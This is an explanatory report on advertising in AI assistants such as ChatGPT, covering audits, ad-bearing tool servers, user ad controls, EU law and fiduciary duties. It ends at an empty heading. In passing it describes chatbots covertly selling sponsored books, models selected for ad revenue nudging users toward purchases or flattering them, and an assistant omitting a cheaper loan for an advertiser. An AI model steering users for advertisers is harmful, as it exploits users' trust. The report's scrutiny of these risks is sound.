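OpenAI promises answer independence, saying that advertisers cannot "shape, rank, or alter" ChatGPT's responses and that an ad is not an endorsement. If this is accurate, and the ad system is as separate from the model as OpenAI describes, an advertiser cannot make ChatGPT disparage a rival's dishwasher, the kind of tactic that worked so well with books.

The closest experimental parallel to ads beside the answer is the chatbot that showed sponsored books first with neutral descriptions, which had only a small effect. Those books appeared unlabeled among the chatbot's own suggestions, so a clearly separate ad might have less influence. But Salvi and colleagues chose their sponsored books at random, whereas OpenAI can match an ad to the conversation, which might give it more influence.

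Outsiders can verify the visible part of the promise. Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) report in *Ads for Agents* that an audit by Lurie and colleagues, *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads* (2026), found that ChatGPT shows ads below the reply, separate from the generated text. Pouryousef and colleagues know of no other audit of ads in a working chatbot.

Checking the replies is harder. A researcher could ask the same shopping questions from a free account with ads and a paid account without them, then compare how often each brand came up. This would detect an instruction that applied only to free users, but if both accounts use the same model, it would miss a bias from training because both would show it.

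A small bias would also take a lot of data to find. Suppose ChatGPT recommends a certain brand in 30% of its replies about dishwashers, and a new version of the model raises this to 32%. Given how many people use ChatGPT, that increase could be worth a lot of money to the manufacturer. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, a researcher would need about 8,400 replies from each version. Even then, the cause could be a good review that the model had picked up rather than advertising.

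The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* points out that users can't audit whether OpenAI has subtly adjusted its answers unless they have access to its training data and methods. This is true of every closed model, including those without ads, but advertising gives people another reason to want such an audit.

### How revenue could influence training

A company could give advertisers no influence over the replies and still end up with a model that helps to sell things. Suppose someone asks why their ten-year-old dishwasher is noisy. One version of the assistant explains how to clean the filter. Another also says that machines of that age are often worth replacing. With personalisation on, ChatGPT's ad system can use the reply in choosing an ad, so the second version is more likely to lead to an ad for a new dishwasher. If that ad earns 12 cents on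 average and an ad for cleaning tablets earns 3 cents, a reply that leads to the dishwasher ad earns four times as much as one that leads to the tablet ad.

If the company compares the two versions partly on revenue, it will tend to keep the one that mentions replacement, even though no advertiser has shaped either reply. Comparing them on revenue could also favour vaguer advice, since a user who has been told which machine is best has less reason to click on an ad for another one.

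CIPPIC, a Canadian internet-law clinic, argues that when advertisers become a product's "second customer" and its main source of revenue, the developer starts to optimise its users for the advertisers' benefit. For assistants, this is still an argument about incentives. There is no public evidence that OpenAI or any other provider has trained or selected a model for advertising revenue, and OpenAI says it puts user trust ahead of revenue. However, the GPT-4o episode shows that a new training signal can change a model's advice without anyone intending it.

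Fear of losing users might restrain a company. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports a survey of 48 people in which 65% called ads within a chatbot's answers unacceptable and 4% called them acceptable. The sample is tiny, but Tang and colleagues found similar hostility. But that fear protects users mainly against ads they would recognise. Most readers in the book experiment didn't notice that a chatbot was actively selling to them, so they would be unlikely to notice if a general assistant suggested buying something new slightly more often.

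### Sponsored agents and ad-serving tools

With OpenAI's Sponsored Agents, the answers themselves are paid for, because a business sponsors the agent the user is talking to. This is more open than hidden sponsorship, since the user reaches the agent by clicking on an ad. OpenAI says that when a user messages an advertiser through an ad, the advertiser sees only those messages, not the user's other chats.

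Knowing that a business is behind the conversation may not help much. In the book experiment, more than half of the people given a warning and labels still chose a sponsored book. But they were using a chatbot that covered the whole catalogue, and people may be warier of one that obviously belongs to a single company. Nobody has published a test of this.

Ads can also enter through the tools an assistant uses. Many assistants can connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for letting a model call tools such as a shop's product search. The tool's output goes into the model's context and can influence the answer like any other text. If a search for slim dishwashers returns paid entries, the model has to decide whether to pass them on and whether to mention the payment.

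In November 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues searched for such ads on 101,363 publicly accessible MCP servers and found signs of advertising on 579 of them, or 0.57%. They collected 6,499 ads from the 226 servers that returned any in their tests. Only 9.3% of the ads had an explicit "sponsored" label, and 42% had none of the five kinds of disclosure they looked for. Most of the ads whose source they could identify came from the tool's own operator, often as links that earn the operator a commission. Many tools returned different ads when a query expressed an intention to buy, but they labelled them the same way.

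These ads are therefore rare but badly labelled. The census couldn't examine servers that require a login, and it checked tools' replies but not what assistants then showed users, so it doesn't measure how many ads reach users. It's unclear how much a promise like answer independence would protect users here, because the assistant's provider may have no dealings with the advertiser. Pouryousef and colleagues propose adding a standard field for each paid item, which the app could show to the user regardless of what the model writes.

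When an AI agent shops for a user, the agent, not the user, reads the ads. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, found that AI agents look through more of a list than people do and are less affected by how high a product ranks. Paying for the top position may therefore influence the choice less than it does on a search page, and a flattering product description may influence it more.

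A companion paper by Wadi and Ma, *Whom Do AI Agents Serve?* (2026), examines how an agent's choices depend on whom it works for. A "Sponsored" label usually makes an agent less likely to pick a product. According to Pouryousef and colleagues, Wadi and Ma found that this effect weakens when the agent is instructed to serve a booking platform. The label would then protect a traveller less, even with the same model and flights.

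### What happened with search engines

Search engines have shown ads beside their results for more than two decades. In 1998, before Google had any advertising, its founders Sergey Brin and Larry Page wrote that advertising-funded search engines would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers". Google later kept paid results separate and labelled them, and OpenAI now does roughly the same.

The wording of such labels affects how often people click on ads. In *Advertising Disclosures* (2012), Edelman and Gilchrist changed the labels on search ads for a random group of users. People clicked on about a quarter fewer ads when the label read "Paid Advertisement" than when it read "Sponsored links" or "Ads". A clear label can therefore help people avoid an ad when it is a separate item that they can skip. But the search engine then gets fewer ad clicks, which gives the company a reason to make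 its labels less clear.

Labels on search ads have become less clear over time. In 2013 the US Federal Trade Commission told search companies that ads had become harder to distinguish from ordinary results in recent years. In January 2020 Google put small website icons beside its ordinary desktop results, in the same position as the label on ads. Many people complained that they could no longer tell the two apart, and Google revised the design within weeks. ChatGPT's ads are clearly labelled, but they are new. Their design in five years will be more informative, because OpenAI may depend on them more by then.

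A search engine can also favour its own services without any advertiser's involvement. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for displaying its own shopping comparison service prominently while demoting rival services. On average, the highest-ranked rival appeared only on the fourth page of results. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the fine in 2024.

An assistant's provider could do the same with its own shopping service, or with businesses that pay for sponsored agents. Researchers have begun to look for simple forms of this. *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations* (2026) audits whether models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google favour themselves when people ask which AI system to use. A full investigation would be much harder. In the Google case, the Commission examined about 1.7 billion search queries, each of which had produced a ranked list showing where rivals stood.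 An assistant usually gives one answer in its own words, based partly on memories that differ from user to user, so there may be no list to compare.

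## Do user controls work?

User controls on feeds have worked only weakly, and few people use them. When outsiders tested YouTube's feedback buttons, the best one prevented 43% of the recommendations it should have stopped and the worst prevented 11%. The switches for ChatGPT's ads should do better, because they cut off whole sources of data instead of only signalling a preference. But personalised ads seem to be on by default for American users, and none of the switches changes what OpenAI trains its models to do.

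### What YouTube's buttons did

The largest independent test of such buttons is *Does this button work?* by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. Its data go back to late 2021, so it describes YouTube as it was then. The researchers had 22,722 volunteers install a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. When a volunteer clicked it, the extension sent YouTube one of four ordinary responses, such as "Dislike", depending on the volunteer's test group. The button did nothing for a control group, according to Popular Science's *Clicking ‘dislike’ on YouTube probably doesn’t do much to customize your feed*.

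The extension then recorded what YouTube recommended. The researchers counted a recommendation as bad if it resembled a video the person had already rejected. These were the results for the pairs of videos that research assistants had compared by hand:

| Response sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
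| Not interested | 11% |

Someone who would otherwise have seen ten such videos would still see about six after blocking the channel and about nine after pressing "Not interested". One volunteer removed from their history a video about a grandmother who ate raw cookie dough, and YouTube was still recommending very similar medical stories three months later.

The two best responses probably worked better because one blocks a source and the other deletes some of the data behind the predictions, whereas a dislike is only one more input to the ranking formula. The measure slightly understates how well the controls work, since a person can reject one medical story and enjoy the next. But YouTube's recommendations can change quickly in response to viewing, as they did for the automated accounts that switched from far-right to moderate videos. The comparison is rough because that experiment used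 different content, but it suggests that YouTube gave much more weight to what people watched than to what they said they didn't want.

### How many people change a setting?

Controls help only the people who use them. *CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025) reports that people rarely use controls such as "See less often", citing a paper on industry practice by Cunningham and others. More people use a control when it is prominent. In the experiment on X's feed, 24% of participants were already using the chronological version, which X offers in a tab at the top of the home page.

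How a company presents a choice also affects what people choose. PPC Land's *ChatGPT Free and Go users in Europe face ads* (2026) mentions research on European websites that make visitors either accept tracking or pay, where between 99% and 99.9% accepted tracking. It's unlikely that nearly everyone wanted to be tracked, so these figures mostly show what people do when refusing costs money.

Low use limits what a control can achieve overall. Suppose 5% of users block channels, and this prevents 43% of their unwanted recommendations. If those users had been getting as many as everyone else, the total would fall by about 2%. A ranking change that prevented 5% of unwanted recommendations for everyone would do more than twice as much. The 2% estimate may be slightly low, because people who block channels probably get more unwanted recommendations than other users.

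It is harder to tell whether changing a default makes people more satisfied, because those who change it differ from other users to begin with. The study by Milli and colleagues avoided this problem, and its participants slightly preferred Twitter's engagement feed to the chronological one. Turning an algorithm off is therefore a crude remedy for someone who only wants it to behave differently.

### Asking for a different feed in words

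CTRL-Rec lets people describe the change they want. A user types a request, such as for posts that explain other points of view, and the recommendations adjust immediately. A language model could judge every item against every request, but a large platform has billions of items, so this would be far too slow. Carroll and colleagues do most of the work in advance:

1. One language model writes sample requests, and another scores how well particular films match them. This produced 220,000 training examples.
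2. The researchers train two embedding models on these scores. One converts a user and their request into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a film. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives an estimate of the language model's score.
3. The system calculates the lists for all the films beforehand. When somebody types a request, it needs only one new list, which it compares with the stored ones.

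Because this is so cheap, the request can affect retrieval as well as the final ranking, and so bring in films that the ordinary system would never have shortlisted. The match then becomes one more term in the ranking formula:

new score = ordinary score + (control weight × match with the request)

In the earlier example of a video feed, an angry political clip beat a cooking lesson by 0.45 to 0.43. Suppose the user now asks for help learning to cook, and the lesson matches this request at 0.9 and the clip at 0.1. With a control weight of 0.1, the lesson wins by 0.52 to 0.46. Any weight above 0.025 is enough. (In their own experiments, the researchers combined the films' positions in two separate rankings, which worked better than adding the scores.)

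The user writes the request, but the company normally sets the control weight. Carroll and colleagues note that platforms usually choose such weights through A/B tests, and suggest that users could set this one themselves. If a company chose the weight by measuring time spent, it could end up so low that a written request had no more effect than YouTube's "Dislike" did.

To test the method on people, the researchers recruited 19 users of Letterboxd, a site for rating films. Each participant spent eight minutes looking for films with filters for genre and decade, and another eight with the filters plus written requests, in varying order. They then rated each version out of seven:

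| | Filters only | Filters and requests |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to express preferences | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| Sense of control | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction with recommendations | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Recommended films already seen | 15% | 5% |
| Recommended films marked "Interested" | 14% | 16% |

All of these differences except the last are statistically significant. Carroll and colleagues conclude that requests don't reduce engagement, but a study of 19 people could easily miss a modest drop. The participants were also film enthusiasts who had sat down to choose something to watch. Someone scrolling through a feed may not stop to write a request, and the study was too short to show whether people keep writing them once the novelty wears off.

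Bluesky, a social network, already lets people choose among custom feeds. Carroll and colleagues describe a project in which Malki and others used language models to build such feeds. Malki's team recommended letting people make small changes while they read, so that building a feed isn't a separate task.

### Profiles that people can read and edit

A written request changes what a system does with its profile of a user, but the profile usually stays hidden. On a feed, the profile is mostly numbers that the user can't interpret. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden Profiles to Governable Personalization*, propose giving people a record they can read, correct and move between services. It would include temporary wishes, such as avoiding emotionally intense material for a week, and limits on what an assistant may do without asking.

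This proposal is untested, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge its difficulties. Plain language is easy for people to read but hard for software to apply consistently. Simple tags are easy for both but can't express exceptions. A full, readable account of someone's life is also more dangerous than a list of numbers if the wrong person gets it. Being able to move a profile is little help if the user can't later withdraw a company's access.

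ChatGPT's saved memories already come fairly close, because users can read them and delete the ones they don't want. The 80 histories that Dash and colleagues studied contained an average of about 26 memories each, which would take a few minutes to check. The home cook from earlier could delete "Finds cooking stressful" and tell ChatGPT to remember that they want to learn. But they would have to know the note existed, and ChatGPT had saved nearly all the memories in the study without an explicit request. The list is also an incomplete profile, since ChatGPT can refer to past chats.

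### What each ChatGPT switch stops

OpenAI gives users of the Free and Go plans several ways to limit ads, where ads are available:

| Control | What it stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off "Personalize ads" | Use of other chats, memories, ad history and stored topics to choose ads | Ads based on the current chat, general location and language |
| Turn off "Past chats and memory" | Use of earlier chats and memories to choose ads | Use of ad history and the current chat, including personalised replies |
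| Delete ads data | Use of the existing ad history and topics | Storage of the deleted data for up to 30 days; chats are unaffected |
| Hide an ad | That ad | Other ads, which the system may choose partly by what the user has hidden |
| Use Temporary Chat | Ads and memory in that chat | Ads in other chats |

People on the Free plan can also remove ads entirely by accepting lower limits on their use of ChatGPT.

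Someone who turns off only "Past chats and memory" may still get ads informed by their memories, because the ad system can use ChatGPT's personalised replies. OpenAI lists those replies as a signal only for people who have personalised ads, so turning off "Personalize ads" should prevent this.

The help page doesn't state the default, but OpenAI's screenshot shows both switches on. Wigington Intelligence's *OpenAI's February 2026 Privacy Policy*, an outside analysis, says personalisation is on by default in the United States. This isn't strong evidence, but it fits how OpenAI has handled marketing cookies, which The Keyword reports have been on by default for free users in the US since April 2026. OpenAI shares cookie and device identifiers with marketing partners to target ads elsewhere. Users can opt out in the settings, but OpenAI doesn't list this option among its controls for ads in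 ChatGPT, so a person could turn off both ad switches and reasonably think they had turned off every ad setting.

The wording may also discourage people from changing the setting. A launch screenshot in Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads Go Live With User Ad Controls* (2026) shows the panel's warning that without personalisation, ads "may not be as relevant to you". The warning is true, but it covers only the drawback of turning personalisation off.

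OpenAI reversed its default for ad personalisation in Europe. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) announced ads in 31 countries from late August. An email to European users said that these ads would not be personalised at first, and that OpenAI would ask each person to opt in before personalising them. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) bases personalised ads on the user's consent. For people who decline, the company relies on its "legitimate interests" to show generic ads, chosen using the current chat, location, time of day and type of device. It also relies on those interests to measure how people respond to ads, even if they decline personalisation.

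If assistants follow the same pattern as feeds, this difference in defaults will affect more people than every other control in the table. In the US, anyone who never opens the settings gets personalised ads, while people in Europe will have to answer a question first. Refusing won't cost them anything, unlike on the websites where 99% accepted, so a much larger share may refuse.

The switches look better designed than YouTube's buttons. Like the two buttons that worked best, they remove a source of information and don't depend on how the system weighs a complaint. Outsiders could check whether the switches work by adapting Mozilla's method. Volunteers would tell ChatGPT that they planned to buy a kayak, set the switches at random, and then start new chats about something unrelated. If kayak ads appeared just as often with personalisation off as with it on, the switch would be failing.

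### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act makes some controls compulsory. Under Article 27, online platforms must explain in plain language the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options for changing them. If there are several options, users must be able to switch between them at any time through a function that is "directly and easily accessible", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Under Article 38, very large platforms and search engines must also offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling. Profiling means using personal data to predict things like someone's interests or behaviour.

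A company can offer a version without profiling and still make it tiresome to use. Facebook and Instagram had a chronological feed but did not save users' choice of it. In October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to keep the setting when Dutch users reopened the app or moved to another section (Golunova, *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users’ right*, 2025). Meta appealed, but it changed its Dutch interface in January 2026 (DSA Observatory, *Ineffective by design*, 2026). It lost the appeal in March (Reuters, *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds*, 2026). That month, at least two years after the EU rules began to apply, EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, complained that YouTube's version without profiling was also counter-intuitive and hard to reach.

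The Digital Services Act now covers at least part of ChatGPT. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated it a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional obligations, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Creatives Unite's *Commission* lists a recommender option without profiling among them.

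How this applies to conversations is less clear. ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, but many chats never search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not its messaging, so the Commission may treat ChatGPT's chat function separately too. They also see a case for requiring OpenAI to assess the chat function's risks as a "related system".

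If ChatGPT searches for dishwashers and uses its memories to decide which ones to mention, that looks much like recommending from a profile. OpenAI could argue that people can already turn memory off or open a Temporary Chat, but the Dutch ruling suggests that regulators should then ask how easy those options are to find and whether they stay on. It is harder to say whether Article 27's duty to disclose parameters applies, because the article names online platforms and not search engines. The same uncertainty applies to a ban on targeting ads with sensitive data such as health information, which the European Parliament's summary also describes as a rule for platforms.

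Other parts of the Act don't depend on users doing anything. OpenAI will have to assess and reduce risks to people's mental wellbeing, among other things, which can mean redesigning a recommender. It will also need a yearly independent audit. Vermeulen and Lemoine add that the company must account for its advertising system in its risk assessment, publish an archive of its ads, and give approved researchers access to data. That could let researchers test the ad switches much better than volunteers with a browser extension could.

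### Who should have to do the work?

The main objection to controls is that they make each user responsible for a problem the company created, while the company keeps optimising for the same thing. For example, OpenAI's setting for training data lets a user stop the company from training on their conversations, but they still get a model trained on other people's. If other people's ratings reward flattery, the model will flatter this user too.

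Defenders of controls can reply that assistants understand instructions far better than feeds did. In 2021, users couldn't tell YouTube that they liked medical videos but not ones about people eating batteries. An assistant can follow an instruction like that, and with memory it can keep following it for months. Asking also comes naturally to people, and some participants in the study by Tang and colleagues told the chatbot to stop showing ads. In simulated flight bookings, a request of about thirty tokens removed nearly all of the bias toward sponsored options.

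This works well for preferences people already have and can put into words, but it doesn't help much with flattery, which people often mistake for objectivity. It also fails when the assistant has influenced the preference. By July, the home cook might sincerely ask for more ready meals, and an assistant that follows instructions perfectly would provide them.

Typed instructions may not affect the ads either. A user who types "stop showing me gadgets" is talking to the model that writes the replies, and by default that model can't see the ads. OpenAI's help page describes switches and menus for controlling ads, but no way to control them by asking the assistant. OpenAI could add one with much the same method as CTRL-Rec, by including the user's standing requests in each ad's relevance score. It could also ask all users for such requests when they first see an ad, which would reach people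 who never open the settings.

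## Would a fiduciary duty resolve the conflict of interest?

A fiduciary duty would resolve part of the conflict. It could stop a provider from taking a lender's money while advising a user about a loan. When American law has imposed such a duty on sellers of retirement products, customers have ended up with better products. The duty would do less about a model whose training has gradually biased it towards selling, because a user could hardly ever prove that this had happened. American lawmakers have mostly tried other kinds of rules for chatbots.

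### Why the law asks more of some advisers

User controls leave people to protect themselves, whereas fiduciary law puts that burden on the adviser when the client can't realistically check the adviser's work. A patient, for example, would have to learn medicine to know whether an operation was necessary.

In *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, Benthall and Shekman (2023) give two justifications for fiduciary duties. The first is that clients become vulnerable when they hand over power, for example over their bodies or their savings. The second, an economic one, is that no contract can list what a lawyer should do in every situation, so the law fills the gaps with broad duties, and a court can judge afterwards whether the lawyer met them.

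Three of these duties matter most for assistants:

- Loyalty means acting in the client's interest and not profiting at the client's expense.
- Care means being competent, which includes finding out what a good adviser would need to know.
- Confidentiality means not disclosing what the client has confided or using it against them.

A car dealer may steer customers towards whichever car earns the dealer the most, as long as the dealer doesn't deceive them, but the law strictly forbids a fiduciary from steering clients for profit in this way. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) gives the example of a trustee who invests a client's money in a venture from which she personally profits. She has breached her duty even if the investment does well, because the client was entitled to a decision made without that conflict of interest.

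### From Facebook to assistants

In a 2014 blog post, *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age*, the law professor Jack Balkin proposed extending these duties to online companies that people trust with sensitive information. Such a company could not use that information against its users, even if its terms of service did not promise this. Balkin also argued that treating companies more like doctors might help privacy laws survive in court, because the First Amendment gives doctors less freedom than strangers to reveal a patient's secrets. The duties would vary with the service, so Facebook's would not have to match a psychotherapist's.

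Richards and Hartzog's *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* proposes a duty that would stop companies from designing products or using data in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them. They base the duty on best interests rather than obedience because few people understand these systems well enough to give complete instructions. When the home cook who wanted to learn in January asks for ready meals in July, an obedient assistant would supply them, while one that served the cook's best interests might first mention the January goal.

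Aguirre and colleagues applied the idea of a fiduciary duty to assistants such as Alexa and Siri, which may seem to act for the user but have a conflict of interest built into their design. According to Benthall and Shekman, the duties suggested for such assistants include avoiding conflicts, disclosing any that might remain, being open about what the system maximises, and asking for the user's input when needed.

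Benthall and Shekman turn fiduciary duties into a six-step procedure for designers and auditors. The steps are to establish what the system is for, identify whom it serves, assess those people's interests, combine the interests if there are several people, check that the system is loyal to the result, and check that it is careful enough for its setting. The third step has the same problem as a feed, because behaviour is a poor guide to people's interests. People may want a fiduciary precisely because they can't act in their own best interest. Benthall and Shekman also advise against letting a system keep learning its goals from live use, since it could manipulate the people it learns from.

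This leaves open whether a general assistant counts as an adviser. Lange thinks it does if the company has invited people to rely on it, whether in words or through the product's design. The signs of such an invitation are what the product is for, how much it encourages people to disclose, and how long the company expects them to keep using it. By this test, an assistant that someone has used for months and trusted with personal details would qualify.

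*AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (Marks, April 2026) argues that Balkin's proposal failed because social networks lacked a defined purpose and users didn't delegate much to them, whereas companies market AI systems as advisers and therapists. Marks would limit the duty to the role the system has taken on. Within that role, the duty would ban kickbacks, and a company could not avoid it through its terms of service.

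### Do the objections to the Facebook version still apply?

Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, doubted that a fiduciary duty would work for Facebook. Their article persuaded many legal scholars, and some of its objections also apply to assistants.

Divided loyalty was their main concern. Facebook's directors must serve its shareholders under the law of Delaware, where the company is incorporated. Addictive use and divisive posts are good for its revenue, but a company loyal to its users would reduce both. Khan and Pozen considered four ways out, which Tuch, in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, describes before replying to them:

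- Directors could put users first, but Delaware law doesn't allow that.
- Loyalty might turn out to be profitable, but Facebook's record suggests that its board doesn't think so.
- Legislators could change corporate law, but supporters of the proposal hadn't asked them to.
- The duty to users could give way whenever it seriously threatened profits, but then very little of it would be left.

Tuch replies that Khan and Pozen have confused the company with its directors. The company would owe a duty to its users, while the directors owe theirs to the company and its shareholders. Directors must keep the company within the law, which would include its legal duty to users. Goldman Sachs and BlackRock, both Delaware corporations, act as fiduciaries for clients while their directors serve shareholders.

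Tuch seems to be right about the law, and the reply applies equally well to an assistant. The financial problem remains. Khan and Pozen point out in *Symposium*, a post introducing their article, that Facebook has little reason to put users first while only advertisers pay it. OpenAI also has paying subscribers and still earns little per user from ads, so loyalty would cost it less now than it would have cost Facebook. It would have much more to lose if it reached its advertising goal for 2030. A legislature that wants this duty would therefore meet less resistance if it acted early.

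Having one identifiable user also removes a conflict between users that a social network can't avoid. The person who posts wants attention and the person who reads may want peace, so Facebook can't be fully loyal to both. In a private conversation about a loan, the assistant's company has only one person to be loyal to. But it trains one model for everybody, and a change that protects some users may make the model worse for others. Lange leaves this problem for later work.

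Khan and Pozen also found the duty too vague. In a 2020 interview with Fitch, Pozen said the proposal amounted to asking companies not to act like "con artists", which many state and federal laws already forbid. If the duty requires more than that, somebody has to decide what is best for each user. Richards and Hartzog would have courts presume that certain practices are disloyal unless the company shows otherwise. Their later article, *The Surprising Virtues of Data Loyalty* (2022), proposes specific rules for five activities, including personalisation and influencing people.

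This objection is weaker for an assistant on questions where professional standards exist, such as those about loans, which have interest rates and fees that anyone can compare. It may be stronger on everything else, because an assistant's work has no fixed scope. Benthall and Shekman note that the law has no all-purpose fiduciaries. An accountant, for example, owes clients loyalty over their accounts but not over their marriages, and a user may ask ChatGPT about both. No professional standard determines whether an assistant should follow the cook's wishes from January or from July.

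Their third worry was that companies would use the duty to escape tougher rules. In 2016, Balkin and the law professor Jonathan Zittrain proposed a "grand bargain" in which companies could choose to become information fiduciaries, and federal law would then override many state and local privacy laws. Pozen called this "a raw deal for the public" and noted that Mark Zuckerberg had shown interest in the idea. Khan and Pozen also feared that a reassuring label would distract from reforms to how these companies make money.

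This objection is just as strong for an assistant that serves one user at a time, and such a bargain would now override more state legislation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year. But the objection is to the bargain, and a legislature could impose the duty without overriding any state law.

In another respect, assistants fit the fiduciary model much better than Facebook did. Khan and Pozen point out that a doctor needs to know a patient's symptoms, while Facebook doesn't need sensitive data to connect friends. An assistant that advises someone about debt does need to know what they owe, but it doesn't need to pass that information to an ad system. A duty of confidentiality would be most useful for preventing that disclosure.

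### What happened with financial advisers

Human financial advisers provide the best evidence, because many of them earn commissions from the companies whose products they recommend. For *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012), Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar sent trained people posing as clients on nearly 300 visits to advisers in the Boston area. Advisers recommended actively managed funds, which charge higher fees, in about half of the visits and cheap index funds in fewer than one in ten. They pushed the expensive funds even on clients who arrived with a cheap, well-diversified portfolio. They also tended to support clients' mistakes when the advisers stood to benefit, and encouraged clients who were chasing recent winners.

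A fiduciary duty can change this. Annuities are retirement products, usually from insurers, and brokers can earn a commission of several per cent for selling one. In *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* (2022), Egan, Ge and Tang found that sales of variable annuities were about five times as sensitive to the broker's financial interests as to the customer's. In 2016 the US Department of Labor issued a rule that would have made brokers fiduciaries when they advised on retirement accounts. Sales of high-expense variable annuities then fell by 52%, partly because insurers offered more low-expense ones. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in 2018.

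*Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2019) compared annuity sales on either side of borders between states whose courts treat brokers as fiduciaries and states whose courts don't. The duty raised customers' risk-adjusted returns by 0.25 percentage points, or about $250 a year on savings of $100,000.

Neither study randomly assigned the duty, but they used different methods and both found that it led people to buy better products. Both studied annuities, where a breach is unusually easy to prove because the product has a price, the commission is on record, and a court can compare the product with others on sale that day. A court would have similar evidence about an assistant that recommends a loan for a commission, but not about one that has become slightly too encouraging about spending money.

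Many companies would rather disclose a conflict of interest than remove it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested disclosure in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Participants briefly saw a jar of coins, then guessed the coins' total value with help from an adviser who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others if it was high.

| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Average guess |
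|---|---|---|
| Accurate guess | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| High guess, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| High guess, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

When people were told about the conflict, they discounted the advice by about $6.00 instead of $3.40. But the advisers had raised their advice by $4, which more than offset the larger discount. The researchers suggest that advisers felt freer to exaggerate once they had given a warning, and also expected people to discount what they said. People who were warned earned less from their guesses than people who weren't.

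If a company selects a language model's replies by how well they sell, and labels make people more sceptical, the selection will favour replies that overcome the scepticism. This can happen even though the model presumably doesn't feel freer to exaggerate because a label has warned the user. In the experiment with sponsored books, labels and a warning did little to protect readers. A duty that a provider could satisfy with a label would probably achieve little.

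### A debt, a question and a lender's ad

Suppose a user tells an assistant in spring that they owe $5,000 on credit cards at 22% interest and have an account at a credit union. In autumn, they ask whether to take out a loan to pay off the cards. The credit union would charge 15%, and a lender that advertises with the assistant's provider would charge 30%. (Some providers may not accept ads from lenders.) If the user owed the full $5,000 for a year, the interest would be $750 at the credit union, $1,100 on the cards and $1,500 with the advertiser, so taking the advertised loan would be worse than keeping the card debt.

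A strict fiduciary duty would bar a provider from profiting from any decision its assistant advises on. A more lenient duty, closer to Balkin's original proposal, would allow the profit if the provider is honest and doesn't use the person's information against them.

| What the provider does | Strict duty | Lenient duty |
|---|---|---|
| The reply recommends the credit union, and a labelled ad for the 30% loan appears because of the question | Breach | Probably no breach |
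| The same, but the ad system also used the remembered debts | Breach | Probably a breach, since the information helped to promote a harmful loan |
| The reply leaves out the credit union because the model has instructions to favour the lender | Breach | Breach |
| Nobody gives such instructions, but the company chose this version of the model partly because it earns more from ads, and it suggests borrowing more readily | Breach | Unclear; perhaps a failure of care |

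OpenAI's promise of answer independence rules out the third case but allows the first. It also allows the second if the user has left personalised ads on and OpenAI accepts the ad.

The strict duty is much easier to enforce because nobody has to work out what the assistant would have said, or which ad would have appeared, without the conflict. In a case about a loan, for example, the user has to show that the assistant gave advice about the loan and that the provider took a lender's money in the same conversation. A screenshot would establish most of this.

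Under the lenient duty, the user has to find out why the ad appeared or why the reply didn't mention the credit union. The evidence is in the provider's logs and the model's instructions. A court can order the provider to hand these over, but the user first needs grounds for suspicion. A presumption of the kind Richards and Hartzog propose would help. If the user showed that the provider had used the debts to choose the ad, the provider would have to prove that this wasn't disloyal. Even then, few people would sue over $750, so enforcement would probably depend on regulators or class actions.

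The fourth case is the hardest, because a single conversation reveals almost nothing about how a company chose its model. Even a researcher would need thousands of replies to detect a small bias. Lange suggests a way around this, which is to examine what the company measures instead of what the model says:

- Measures of real benefit to users create no conflict.
- Satisfaction ratings are an imperfect guide, so relying on them is first a question of care. It becomes disloyal if the company knows they are misleading and leaves the problem alone because fixing it would reduce engagement.
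- Measures tied to retention or revenue create a conflict as soon as they influence the model, whether or not anyone comes to harm.

A regulator could check this in the company's records of why it launched one version over another. Lange would require companies to keep such records and to have outsiders review how they train and test their models.

Lange applies a rule from fiduciary law to the conflict itself. A company must eliminate a conflict if it can, and otherwise neutralise it, for example by keeping the people responsible for engagement away from those who design the training. If it can do neither, it must stop the activity. Lange expects neutralising to be harder for assistants than for human advisers, because a company may be training its model on the engagement measure that creates the conflict, whereas an adviser's commission is separate from the advice.

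The lender could also be liable. In TeachPrivacy's *AI Companies Should Have Information Fiduciary Duties*, the law professor Daniel Solove points out that people who knowingly help a fiduciary breach a duty can be held responsible. In a 1965 case, a court held that an insurance company could be liable for persuading a doctor to break a patient's confidence. A lender that only bought an ad probably knew too little to be liable. But a lender that had given ChatGPT's ad system a "context hint" about people who can't pay their bills would find it harder to claim ignorance in court.

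### What American law covers now

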